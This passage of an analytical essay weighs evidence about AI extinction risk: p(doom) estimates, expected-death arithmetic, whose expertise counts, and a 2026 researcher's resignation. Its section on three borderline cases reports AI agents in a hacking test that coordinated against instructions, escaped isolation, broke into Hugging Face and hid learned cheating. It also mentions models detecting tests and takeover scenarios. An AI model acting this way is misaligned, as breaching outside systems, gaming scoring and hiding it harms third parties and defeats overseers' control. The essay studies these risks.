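Price also borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both, the standard of proof depends on which mistake is worse. Price concluded that people who want to set the risk of extinction aside carry a much heavier burden of proof than people who want to look into it, even when both are experts.

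The arithmetic behind this is short. A 0.1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people is

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths.

The 8 million deaths in this calculation are an average of two possible outcomes, a 999 in 1,000 chance that nobody dies and a 1 in 1,000 chance that everybody does. By this reasoning, if it makes sense to work hard to prevent a disaster that would certainly kill 8 million people, it would make sense to work about as hard to prevent this one.

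In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) used the same calculation to estimate the value of reducing the risk. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who until recently worried more about climate change, had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He reasoned that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. If the whole risk were 0.1 percent, they would have to eliminate it to achieve that. If the risk were 5 percent and nobody knew how to reduce it, the expected deaths would be 400 million, but work on the risk would save no lives, except perhaps through research into what might reduce it.

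Some advocates of a low bar avoid multiplying altogether. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive makes the danger credible enough to justify urgent research and precautions. The 1 percent is the chance that the technology arrives, which may be easier to judge than the chance that it kills everyone. One reader objected that the starting estimate for any given decade should be far below 1 percent, and that current language models are no reason to raise it because, in the reader's view, they lack abilities that human-level AI would need. Even a low bar requires some evidence, and the post and the reader disagree over whether recent progress in AI provides it.

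Richards and colleagues and Price are closer in their views than their titles suggest. Richards and colleagues would fund some research into extinction risk, and Price mainly asks influential people to stop dismissing that risk. They disagree about whether it should be a global priority. It seems reasonable to require less evidence for funding a few laboratories than for closing down an industry, and a single standard of evidence for "attention" hides this difference.

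### Whether the sum proves too much

One objection to the calculation is that nobody knows where the 0.1 percent comes from. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which considers three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

A forecaster could estimate the probability of extinction by AI by counting similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but extinction by AI has no good reference class, or set of similar events. The forecaster could instead reason from a theory. Astronomers can use physics and their observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often a large one should occur, but nobody has equations for how companies and governments will handle a superintelligence. The forecaster could also rely on judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor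 argue that the resulting number is a feeling.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had participants debate one another for months. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record on other questions, put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the chart. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

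Choosing a different reference class moves the number even further. *AI might kill everyone*, another forum post, is by someone who puts doom at a few percent. A reader replied that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction in any ten years, and guessed that the true figure for humans was lower still. Mammals don't build new technologies, so the comparison leaves out the very thing in dispute. Multiplying each figure by 8 billion gives this range:

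| Probability of human extinction | Where it comes from | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million over ten years, any cause | The forum reader's guess | 800 |
| 1 in 100,000 over ten years, any cause | Lifespan of mammal species | 80,000 |
| 0.38 percent by 2100, from AI | Median superforecaster | 30 million |
| 3 percent by 2100, from AI | Median AI expert | 240 million |
| Over 10 percent within ten years, from AI | Hubinger | Over 800 million |

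The largest figure is a million times the smallest, and the sum itself gives no help in choosing between them.

Price had anticipated this objection. He answered that AI and *Challenger* differ only in degree, since Boisjoly had no large statistical trials either, and that people who manage risks often have to use rough expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. He is right about doing nothing, but the comparison gives AI forecasters too much credit. The *Challenger* engineers, as Price admits, had designed the system whose failure they predicted, whereas nobody has designed a superintelligence.

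The other objection is that the same calculation would justify attention to any catastrophe someone can imagine. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises to save a trillion lives by magic in return. You don't believe him, but if you multiply a trillion lives by even a tiny chance that he is honest, you seem obliged to pay. Richards and colleagues made a similar complaint about extinction warnings, comparing them to Pascal's wager on the existence of God. Once someone treats an outcome as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else.

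An expected-death calculation that counts only the eight billion people alive today has finite stakes, so it can dismiss a danger as well as endorse one. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone, for example, gives less than a hundredth of an expected death. The infinite version of the argument applies to people who also count everyone who might ever be born. The finite version is still open to abuse, because anyone can assign a 0.1 percent probability to any story. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of forecasters who announce an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years.

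Price answered the mugging objection by saying that claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny". A contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum thread made the same point about people who had dismissed such arguments as "mathematical blackmail". But this reply relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. An advocate of the low bar has to answer both objections, and can't do so by citing a survey of probability estimates.

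I think the solution is to give up the exact number and give reasons why AI differs from the aliens. Nobody is building aliens, but large companies are spending heavily to build AI systems more capable than people. Some of the specialists doing the work are frightened of it, and existing systems have already broken rules in ways their makers did not intend. These reasons can show that the chance is too high to ignore, even if they can't establish whether it is 0.4 percent or 3 percent. But they don't justify ranking AI against malaria by multiplying the chance by the harm.

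Narayanan and Kapoor argue that advocates who use high risk estimates to justify policies that would limit people's freedom must justify those estimates. They put the burden of proof on whoever would restrict AI because they fear needless coercion, whereas Price puts it on whoever dismisses the danger because he fears a missed catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and a reader of their essay asked why they don't also require that policies help if the risk is high. Their argument shows that the probability is unknown, which doesn't mean it is low.

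### What p(doom) can mean

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The phrase began as an inside joke among online rationalists in the late 2000s, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, and became widely known in 2023. Yudkowsky's figure is 95 to 100 percent, Hinton's is 10 to 20, and the investor Marc Andreessen's is zero. In September 2026 the phrase reached people who were new to the subject, when Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views and Hubinger publicly backed him.

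Two people who give the same p(doom) may mean different things. King (2024) pointed out in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that the term can refer to AI killing everyone within 5 to 10 years or within 80 to 200. Dario Amodei's 25 percent is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. It also helps to split the number into the chance that someone builds human-level AI and the chance of doom if they do. Suppose one person thinks such AI is certain to arrive and has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, while another thinks it has a 10 percent chance of arriving and is certain to kill everyone if it does. Both have a p(doom) of 10 percent, but the first will want to make AI safer and the second will want to stop anyone from building it.

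Numbers also change as people repeat them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade" accurately, but a few paragraphs later gave it as a chance of over 10 percent "by 2030". For a 10 percent chance, shortening the period from ten years to four raises the implied annual risk from about 1 percent to about 2.6 percent. Her slip supports her argument that readers should distrust such figures.

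In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz concluded from the spread of forecasts that "we are clueless". The article set nine forecasters' estimate of 30.5 percent beside the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. Some of that gap comes from the difference in questions, because the higher figure was for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 and the lower one was for complete extinction by 2100. The tournament's gap between 3 and 0.38 percent is harder to explain away, because both groups answered the same question.

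Even a precise p(doom) is a degree of belief, unlike the probability that a coin lands heads, which anyone can check by tossing it many times. *Not Even Wrong* asks what could show that a p(doom) of 30 percent was mistaken. Neither outcome would, because the forecaster gave a 70 percent chance to things going well and a 30 percent chance to everyone dying.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is weaker evidence about their extinction estimate than one might expect, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and the events they forecast are spread evenly from impossible to certain. One reports the true probabilities, while the other never goes below 1 percent and so overstates the probability of every rarer event. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1 percent, and on those events the forecasters'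 scores differ by roughly a hundredth of a point under the usual logarithmic rule. Averaged over all events, the gap is about one ten-thousandth of a point, while chance moves each individual score by about three-tenths. It would take on the order of 100 million forecasts for the better forecaster to come out reliably ahead. An excellent record on elections therefore can't establish whether someone's 1 percent estimate for extinction should be one in a million.

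Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, judging the newer estimates no more rigorous than the earlier ones. They defended forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts other questions about AI. Kantrowitz went further and called the risk "completely unquantifiable". He wrote that a percentage makes a guess look like mathematics and that the predictions are science fiction for now, but he thought it unwise to dismiss the fears behind them. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, joked that anyone who finds the question too complicated can "just make up a number".

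Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who had spent much of their careers arguing against environmental predictions of apocalypse, objected to using extinction as the test of a serious risk. They pointed to a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few working warheads. Such a war would still kill hundreds of millions of people, or perhaps billions. The two writers concluded that a debate fixed on extinction neglects catastrophes that are more plausible and bad enough to warrant concern.

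This is a good objection to the word "extinction", but it doesn't weaken the argument for a low bar. The superforecasters gave a 2.1 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Excluding the 0.38 percent chance of extinction leaves about 1.7 percent, which still amounts to at least 14 million expected deaths, about half as many as from extinction. These are rough calculations from disputed numbers, but they suggest that someone who accepts Price's rule should worry about large disasters as well as extinction.

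Defenders of p(doom) can say that it works as a crude signal. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a survey in which the middle half of AI researchers gave estimates from 1 to 25 percent, and takes it as a sign that the field can't agree on anything. A reader replied that 2 percent and 17 percent call for much the same policy, trying to make the risk far smaller. If so, it's enough to know whether someone's number is close to zero. But listeners interpret the numbers differently. Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15 percent as techno-optimistic. Axios observed that inside an AI lab 10 percent can be shorthand for great uncertainty, while everyone else hears it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave one-in-ten odds of disaster for the next generation of aircraft.

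*Not Even Wrong* proposes replacing p(doom) with claims that can be proved false, such as a prediction that models beyond some level of ability will resist correction. Governments already prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability for the next one. I find the proposal persuasive for research and for most policy. But it doesn't tell voters how frightened the experts are, and a phrase like "quite worried" is no more precise than 10 percent.

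### Three cases that straddle the line

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A week later, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own and had come from a test of hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to understand how the test was scored.

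A year earlier, most people would have considered a story about AI agents secretly cooperating to break out of a test speculative. Now the event is documented, and people interpret it in opposite ways. Kantrowitz saw "a glimpse" of what the industry fears, and wondered what would happen if such systems could control robots and not just websites. The Breakthrough Journal article describes ordinary software trouble. By its account, training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught, so the agents had learned to cheat and hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured enclosure, with its standard safeguards switched off. The article compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft until something breaks, and reports no clear evidence of dangerous misbehaviour in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

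These accounts hardly differ on the facts. Breakthrough Journal's explanation is also less reassuring than the article suggests, because a system can be dangerous without consciousness or a will of its own. Training that rewards results and misses some of the cheating will produce systems that cheat, and more capable systems can do more harm by cheating. The article's case on how far to generalise is stronger. The intrusion is good evidence that agents can coordinate against their instructions and get into other people's computers, but weak evidence about how a product with its safeguards on would behave, and no evidence that people could not shut such a system down. In Richards and colleagues' terms, the intrusion was a checkpoint. As they had expected, it was visible and came long before any catastrophe, but the enclosure meant to hold the agents had already failed.

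Job losses are hard to place for a different reason. El Louadi lists "300M+ jobs at risk" among his observable risks, but this is a forecast, as is a takeover by a superintelligence. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci instead grouped mass unemployment with the distant risks at her keynote at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, in late 2025. Landymore reports in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating* that when someone in the audience told her that present dangers such as chatbot addiction were already well known, she replied, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction."

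El Louadi and Tufekci both want more attention to present-day harms, but one treats job loss as documented and the other treats it as speculative. Separating the work that translators have already lost from mass unemployment resolves the disagreement. The first is documented, and the second is a projection that might come true. A government that starts planning for mass unemployment before it happens is following Price's rule.

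AI-assisted bioweapons are the hardest of the three cases. Axios lists them among the ways people expect AI to cause a catastrophe, because AI could make such weapons much easier to design. Biological weapons already exist, but it is uncertain how much an AI model adds to what a would-be attacker could already do. Researchers can study this without waiting for an attack, for instance by comparing how volunteers with a model and volunteers with only a search engine perform on harmless versions of the necessary steps. There can therefore be strong evidence for a risk before anyone has been harmed, and such a risk doesn't fit in a table with only "observable" and "speculative" columns.

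Testing by specialists would also answer a complaint in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. The columnist argued that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. A biologist can judge a claim about a virus better than a programmer can. The usual opponents agree more about biological threats than about other dangers. Richards and colleagues wanted everyone to be "ringing alarm bells" if governments were building autonomous weapons with biowarfare capabilities, with or without a superintelligence, and the Breakthrough Journal writers count bioweapons among the familiar dangers.

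### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed in 2025 that existential risk might grow out of documented harms. She distinguishes decisive risk, which comes from a single abrupt event such as a takeover by an AI system, from accumulative risk, which builds up through many smaller harms that weaken society's ability to recover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, in which AI systems manipulate people, make computer networks and biological research less secure, extend surveillance, destabilise the economy and infringe rights. None of these harms would end civilisation by itself, but each makes the others harder to deal with. Trust declines, and eventually a shock that society would once have survived causes it to collapse permanently.

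In the same year, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a similar process, which they called gradual disempowerment. In their account, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over work that used to require humans, and this can happen without any AI system rebelling.

If something like this is right, the choice between addressing present-day harms and preventing extinction is partly a false one. A regulator who reduces manipulation by chatbots also reduces existential risk, so the high-bar and low-bar arguments support the same work. The components are well enough evidenced to satisfy El Louadi, and the possible outcome is bad enough to satisfy Price. Gradual risk also weakens the case for waiting, because harms that build up slowly may never reach a point that anybody recognises as the time to act.

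The choice between focusing on speculative and documented risks does not go away entirely. Evidence for each harm does not show that the harms will combine into an irreversible collapse, which is as speculative as a takeover. Someone who expects a decisive catastrophe can accept everything Kasirzadeh says and still think that better rules on surveillance would do nothing to stop a superintelligence from escaping control.

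Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both gradual scenarios leave out organised resistance. In Kasirzadeh and in Kulveit and colleagues, he finds feedback that reinforces society's slide towards disaster but none that dampens it. He thinks history makes so little resistance unlikely. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI in 2023. He also doubts that a single decline would spread over the whole world, because Europe, China and the United States regulate AI so differently.

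Jedlička's point about missing resistance is convincing, but it doesn't follow that the risk is smaller. He concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and suppose that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Jedlička expects that resistance could lead to serious conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. Such conflict may leave a society less able to handle a crisis, which is close to what Kasirzadeh fears.

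He also argues that expectations can change the outcome before the technology does. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A widespread belief that AI will take over could likewise set off strikes, bans or a race between governments, none of which a projection of current trends would show. This complicates any p(doom), because a 10 percent risk if governments carry on as they are is a different forecast from a 10 percent risk after the public has heard the number and reacted to it. An astronomer can calculate the risk from an asteroid on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no such baseline, because people build it and, as a reader pointed out to Narayanan and Kapoor, companies work on making it controllable as part of making it useful.

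## Whose expertise counts

Forecasts about AI depend partly on what companies decide to build and whether governments stop them. Someone who understands how a language model works may have no special insight into either, so arguments about AI risk often turn into arguments about who is qualified to discuss it. This happened on an unusual scale in September 2026, after a 27-year-old researcher left his job.

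### Four grounds for being heard

Engineers and AI researchers can claim a hearing because they have technical knowledge of the systems. Historians, sociologists, economists and lawyers know how technologies affect society. Other people know a system because it has harmed them. Everyone who has to live with the consequences has a democratic right to a say, even if they know nothing about AI.

| Ground | Questions it qualifies a person to answer | Questions it leaves open |
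|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | What can this model do? When does it cheat or ignore instructions? | Whether companies and governments will use the model wisely |
| Knowledge of technology's effects on society | Who adopts a new tool, who loses by it, and how do institutions react when it fails? | What the next model will be able to do |
| Experience of harm | What does a welfare algorithm do to claimants? Can they get a mistake corrected? | How common the harm is, and what in the software causes it |
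| Democratic right | How much risk should a society accept, and for whose benefit? | Any question of fact |

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of what benefit claimants can know before officials do. In the years after 2015 the government used an automated system, far simpler than modern AI, to find people who had received too much in benefits. It took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars between July and December, lost the job, and claimed benefits from January, correctly reporting no income. The system would assume earnings of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 without pay, and the government would demand money back. Claimants could see from their own payslips that their debts were false, but not how many other people had received false debts. The government conceded only in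 2019 that debts calculated this way were unlawful.

No single field of expertise is enough to say how likely an AI takeover is. An engineer can judge whether a model could break into a power company's network, but whether the company would notice and whether rival governments would cooperate to shut the model down are questions about institutions. Technical experts answer such questions too, often without mentioning that they are doing so. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports openly available models, doubts in his newsletter, Interconnects, that AI systems will soon improve themselves beyond human control. One of his reasons is that people are a bottleneck, since they still have to build the models and decide how an organisation divides up its resources. That is a claim about organisations, which someone who studies them could test better than most programmers.

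The democratic argument for giving the public a say doesn't depend on what people know. A referendum can't establish whether a model can hack a bank. But if the question is whether to accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in exchange for faster medical progress, an engineer's preference should count for no more than a bus driver's. *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, a Talking Points Memo column, reports that a significant number of senior people in the industry have told its writer that they are making decisions the public should be making. It points out that governments have long treated some kinds of cryptography as munitions and decided who may have them.

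A public right to decide can mean little if someone else chooses the options and the advisers. Anja Kaspersen and Kobi Leins raised this problem in Carnegie Council's *Who Decides Who Decides What Conversations Are Allowed About Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), asking who runs and pays for prominent events on AI. Their colleague Wendell Wallach, who works on machine ethics, had told them that organisers deliberately left him out of important events because he asked what making an ethical choice involves.

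### A resignation in September 2026

Jacob Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his posts. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but felt they must win the race because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

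Evan Hubinger, the head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance of human extinction within the next ten years at over 10 percent. He also wrote that current models are not an extinction threat and that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, though these points got less attention. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Another colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, as reported in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

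The next day Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano's warning may be more informative than Hinton's, which was already familiar. Christiano had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

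Others were unimpressed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of a "doom loop" and said Coxon's message put everyone's fears into one well-written tweet. The AI researcher Gary Marcus worried about cyberattacks and disinformation but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everybody.

Much of the criticism was about Coxon's standing. A commentator at The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, complained that he was neither senior nor highly specialised and that the national coverage left out how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. But Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) had reported the day after he resigned that he had been there for four months. The commentator also thought Coxon had joined intending to quit. Coxon says he first decided simply to leave, and only later thought that resigning could be useful.

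How much his rank matters depends on what he was claiming. He told WIRED that people at Anthropic used the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time", which a junior employee can hear as well as a senior one, and several colleagues then confirmed the general picture. His warning to *The Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 was a forecast, and three years of pretraining work gives him only part of the knowledge needed to make it. He also wrote that nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack", its internal chat system. He needed no expertise to say that, because it is a claim about who should decide.

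Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, which suggests that he had revealed hidden wrongdoing. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He also wrote in his post that neither company was acting responsibly. The two statements are consistent if he considers taking part in the race irresponsible in itself. If he revealed anything, it was what people inside the companies believe.

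"The people building AI" is also a vague group. Lambert thinks that a substantial number of employees at the leading companies share Coxon's views, though he isn't sure they are a majority. AI researchers in general appear to have other priorities. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threat was not the main answer. This doesn't show that researchers think the risk is negligible, since a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could still worry most about disinformation, which is certain to happen. But it does show that Anthropic's staff shouldn't be taken to speak for the whole field.

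### Why this warning spread

According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), people with more seniority and better credentials than Coxon had said much the same thing at least four times since 2023. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million in two days. Coxon passed 100 million views within days, at least 16 times Leike's figure, and later 150 million. Some reports gave these views as a number of people, which overstates his audience because X can count the same person more than once.

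Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at *Fortune*, attributes much of the difference to data centres, which were hardly a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023. In February and March 2026, three trackers found that public opinion on them had moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about electricity prices. People who already resented the industry may have been readier to believe the worst about it. This is plausible, but Lichtenberg has no evidence that the people who shared Coxon's posts were the ones angry about data centres, and people can oppose data centres without expecting AI to cause human extinction.

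His other explanation comes from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described the availability cascade, in which people repeat a belief and it comes to seem more plausible simply because they keep encountering it. A closely related process can mislead even careful people. Suppose two people publicly endorse a claim. A third person privately has mild doubts but reasons that two endorsements outweigh them, and joins in. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a thousand endorsements may reflect the independent judgement of only two people. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so, as Lichtenberg notes, the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him over Sharma or Hinton.

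The same caution applies, less strongly, to the experts who backed Coxon. Hubinger, Marks and Benton know far more about AI than most people who shared the posts, but they work at the same company and presumably discuss these questions with one another. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if each had reached the same view independently.

Lambert thinks earlier warnings didn't catch on because the public wasn't ready for them, and that fear spread this time because the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's recent results in mathematics had made people more receptive. He also notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert suspects, without offering proof, that Coxon asked advocacy groups to amplify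 his posts, which Lambert considers normal practice. He rejects the idea of a conspiracy, mainly because nobody involved seems to have expected anything like this response.

There are too few cases to separate these explanations, but another difference is easier to verify. Leike and Hinton had left their companies when they spoke, whereas in September people who still worked at Anthropic supported the warning under their own names, and one of them attached a number to it. This part of the story had the most to do with expertise. Luck probably mattered too, because whether a post spreads can depend on which accounts share it first, and an audience that finds its experts this way is not choosing them for their knowledge.

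### Bender's complaint and the insiders' reply

Prospect reported that Emily Bender lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She objected that journalists greet people from the industry with amazement, whether they promise miracles or predict doom, and ignore critics or put them in what she calls the "sceptics box". She wants many kinds of expertise to counter the power that technology companies are gathering.

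The writer in *Prospect* saw Derbyshire's reaction to Hinton as a symptom of the industry's years of cultivating an image of geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. The presenter's shock may have been sincere and even reasonable. The better criticism is that it stopped her from enquiring further. She could have asked Hinton how he arrived at his figure, what would make him lower it, and which parts of it depended on his views about governments rather than neural networks.

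*Prospect* gives a good example of technical authority stretching too far. Hinton suspects that today's AI systems are conscious, but few cognitive scientists agree. One of them, Anil Seth, thinks people see consciousness in chatbots because they associate it with language and intelligence. Hinton's Nobel Prize was for work on AI, which gives him no obvious advantage over Seth on consciousness. But the risk of an AI takeover doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, so Hinton could be wrong about consciousness and still be right about that risk.

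Bender also objects to the choice of question. In a November interview with El Español, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she said that the doomers and the boosters tell the same story, in which all-powerful machines are inevitable and nearly here. She said the media then allow only two positions, that these machines are good or that they are bad. In May, she and Alex Hanna had made a similar objection to a panel on the existential threat of AI hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders, in an episode of their podcast called *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026). One of the panel's speakers was Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

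One reply is that insiders see systems that others cannot, because companies test models for months before releasing them. Coxon told Axios that models now recognise when somebody is testing them, which used to be science fiction and is "just a daily fact" of the work. Insiders have also been right before. Lambert, who finds Anthropic's staff "out of touch" and compares the atmosphere in the labs to religion, admits that the early believers in today's AI repeatedly forecast its abilities better than he could have.

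This reply is strong about what current systems can do but much weaker about extinction, because Coxon and Hubinger agree that current models could not cause it. They fear a future system, which they have not seen either. Their access may let them learn sooner than the rest of us how fast progress is going, and that matters for a forecast about the next few years. But anyone can examine the argument that rapid progress leads to human extinction, and Lambert's criticism of it uses examples from the public record.

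Insiders also don't always see what is happening in their own laboratories. Lambert, citing OpenAI's review of the summer's incidents, writes that the misbehaviour developed over months and that in some cases the company did not know about the hacks for weeks. Part of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that investigated it. A reader who disagreed with Lambert quoted the organisations' finding that the agents knew the attack was out of scope and sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but very rarely held back because of it. Outsiders with access can therefore combine much of an insider's knowledge with some distance from the company. Lambert asks the labs to be more open so that more scientists can work on the problem.

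Bender's position also has a weakness. Working at Anthropic doesn't in itself make someone right or wrong about the future. When she calls the industry's talk of powerful machines a fiction, she is making a technical claim, and technical evidence can count against it. Tech Policy Lab quoted her in May 2026 on the companies' "unsubstantiated claims of power". Two months later, agents broke into a real company's systems. As a linguist, she is well placed to judge whether a chatbot understands what it writes, and she may well be right that it understands nothing. But an agent can steal a password without understanding anything in her sense.

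### Who gets quoted, and who is missing

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford's Reuters Institute counted the sources in 760 articles about AI from British news outlets. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, and about one in eight mentioned Elon Musk. The count supports Bender's general complaint, but it covers one country over eight months, well before ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence about 2026.

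The Next Web's summary of reactions to the Coxon episode reports the views of 15 people. Seven were working for OpenAI or Anthropic, had just left, or were about to join the board of OpenAI's foundation. Five were politicians or government officials. The other three were the AI researchers Hinton, Marcus and Yoshua Bengio. The summary included sceptics, as Marcus and Michael both rejected the warning, but no social scientists and nobody whom an AI system had harmed. One article proves little about the press in general. Still, *Prospect* covered the same events by turning to a linguist, a neuroscientist, a philosopher of technology and a specialist in science policy, so editors can find other kinds of experts if they want them.

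The same narrowness can affect the advice that governments read. The Talking Points Memo columnist praised a RAND report on AI risk for recommending that public institutions make the decisions. But he then found that its footnotes overwhelmingly cited a small circle of writers, among them Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the institutes around them. He distrusts these people's values and reasoning, and concluded that he lacked "reliable narrators", though he didn't know who would be reliable. His dislike of the circle is not an argument against its claims, and for years few others wrote about the subject. But the footnotes show that a report from a large and respected institution can add less independent checking than the institution's name suggests.

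Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who explores the faults of AI systems, argues in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025) for inviting more doubters. He compares attending a conference on artificial general intelligence to a service in somebody else's church. He describes the people as friendly, sincere and often expert, but he is troubled by a ritual he has noticed in policy meetings, where anyone who raises a doubt first apologises for sounding like a sceptic. The apology seems to make the speaker more credible. The shared vocabulary has a similar effect, because people who thought human-level AI inevitable developed much of it, and anyone who uses other words sounds like an outsider.

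Salvaggio thinks this does practical damage. Officials who hear that today's systems are a few years from superhuman intelligence may trust those systems now with work they can't do. Talk of scheming machines also hides the people who set the machines' goals and decide where to use them. He compares AI with the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design got ahead of its safety and led to important changes in how companies built cars. Nobody at the conferences wants to discuss corporate power, he says, because it counts as politics, whereas everyone can agree to be in favour of "safety".

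In October 2025 he called the machine "hopelessly stupid", which is hard to maintain about the agents of July 2026. But his warning about misplaced trust still holds, because a system can be brilliant at finding security holes and unreliable at assessing a benefits claim. Meetings also need doubters, whether or not they turn out to be right. If everyone has to profess belief before speaking, nobody can tell whether the group agrees because of the evidence.

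Zeynep Tufekci made a related case in her NeurIPS keynote, "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" According to Futurism, she argued that focusing on artificial general intelligence, which may never be possible, misses the larger picture. Social scientists can contribute here because historians and sociologists know a good deal about how people adopted earlier technologies, including who lost work, how users changed the product and how long regulators took to respond.

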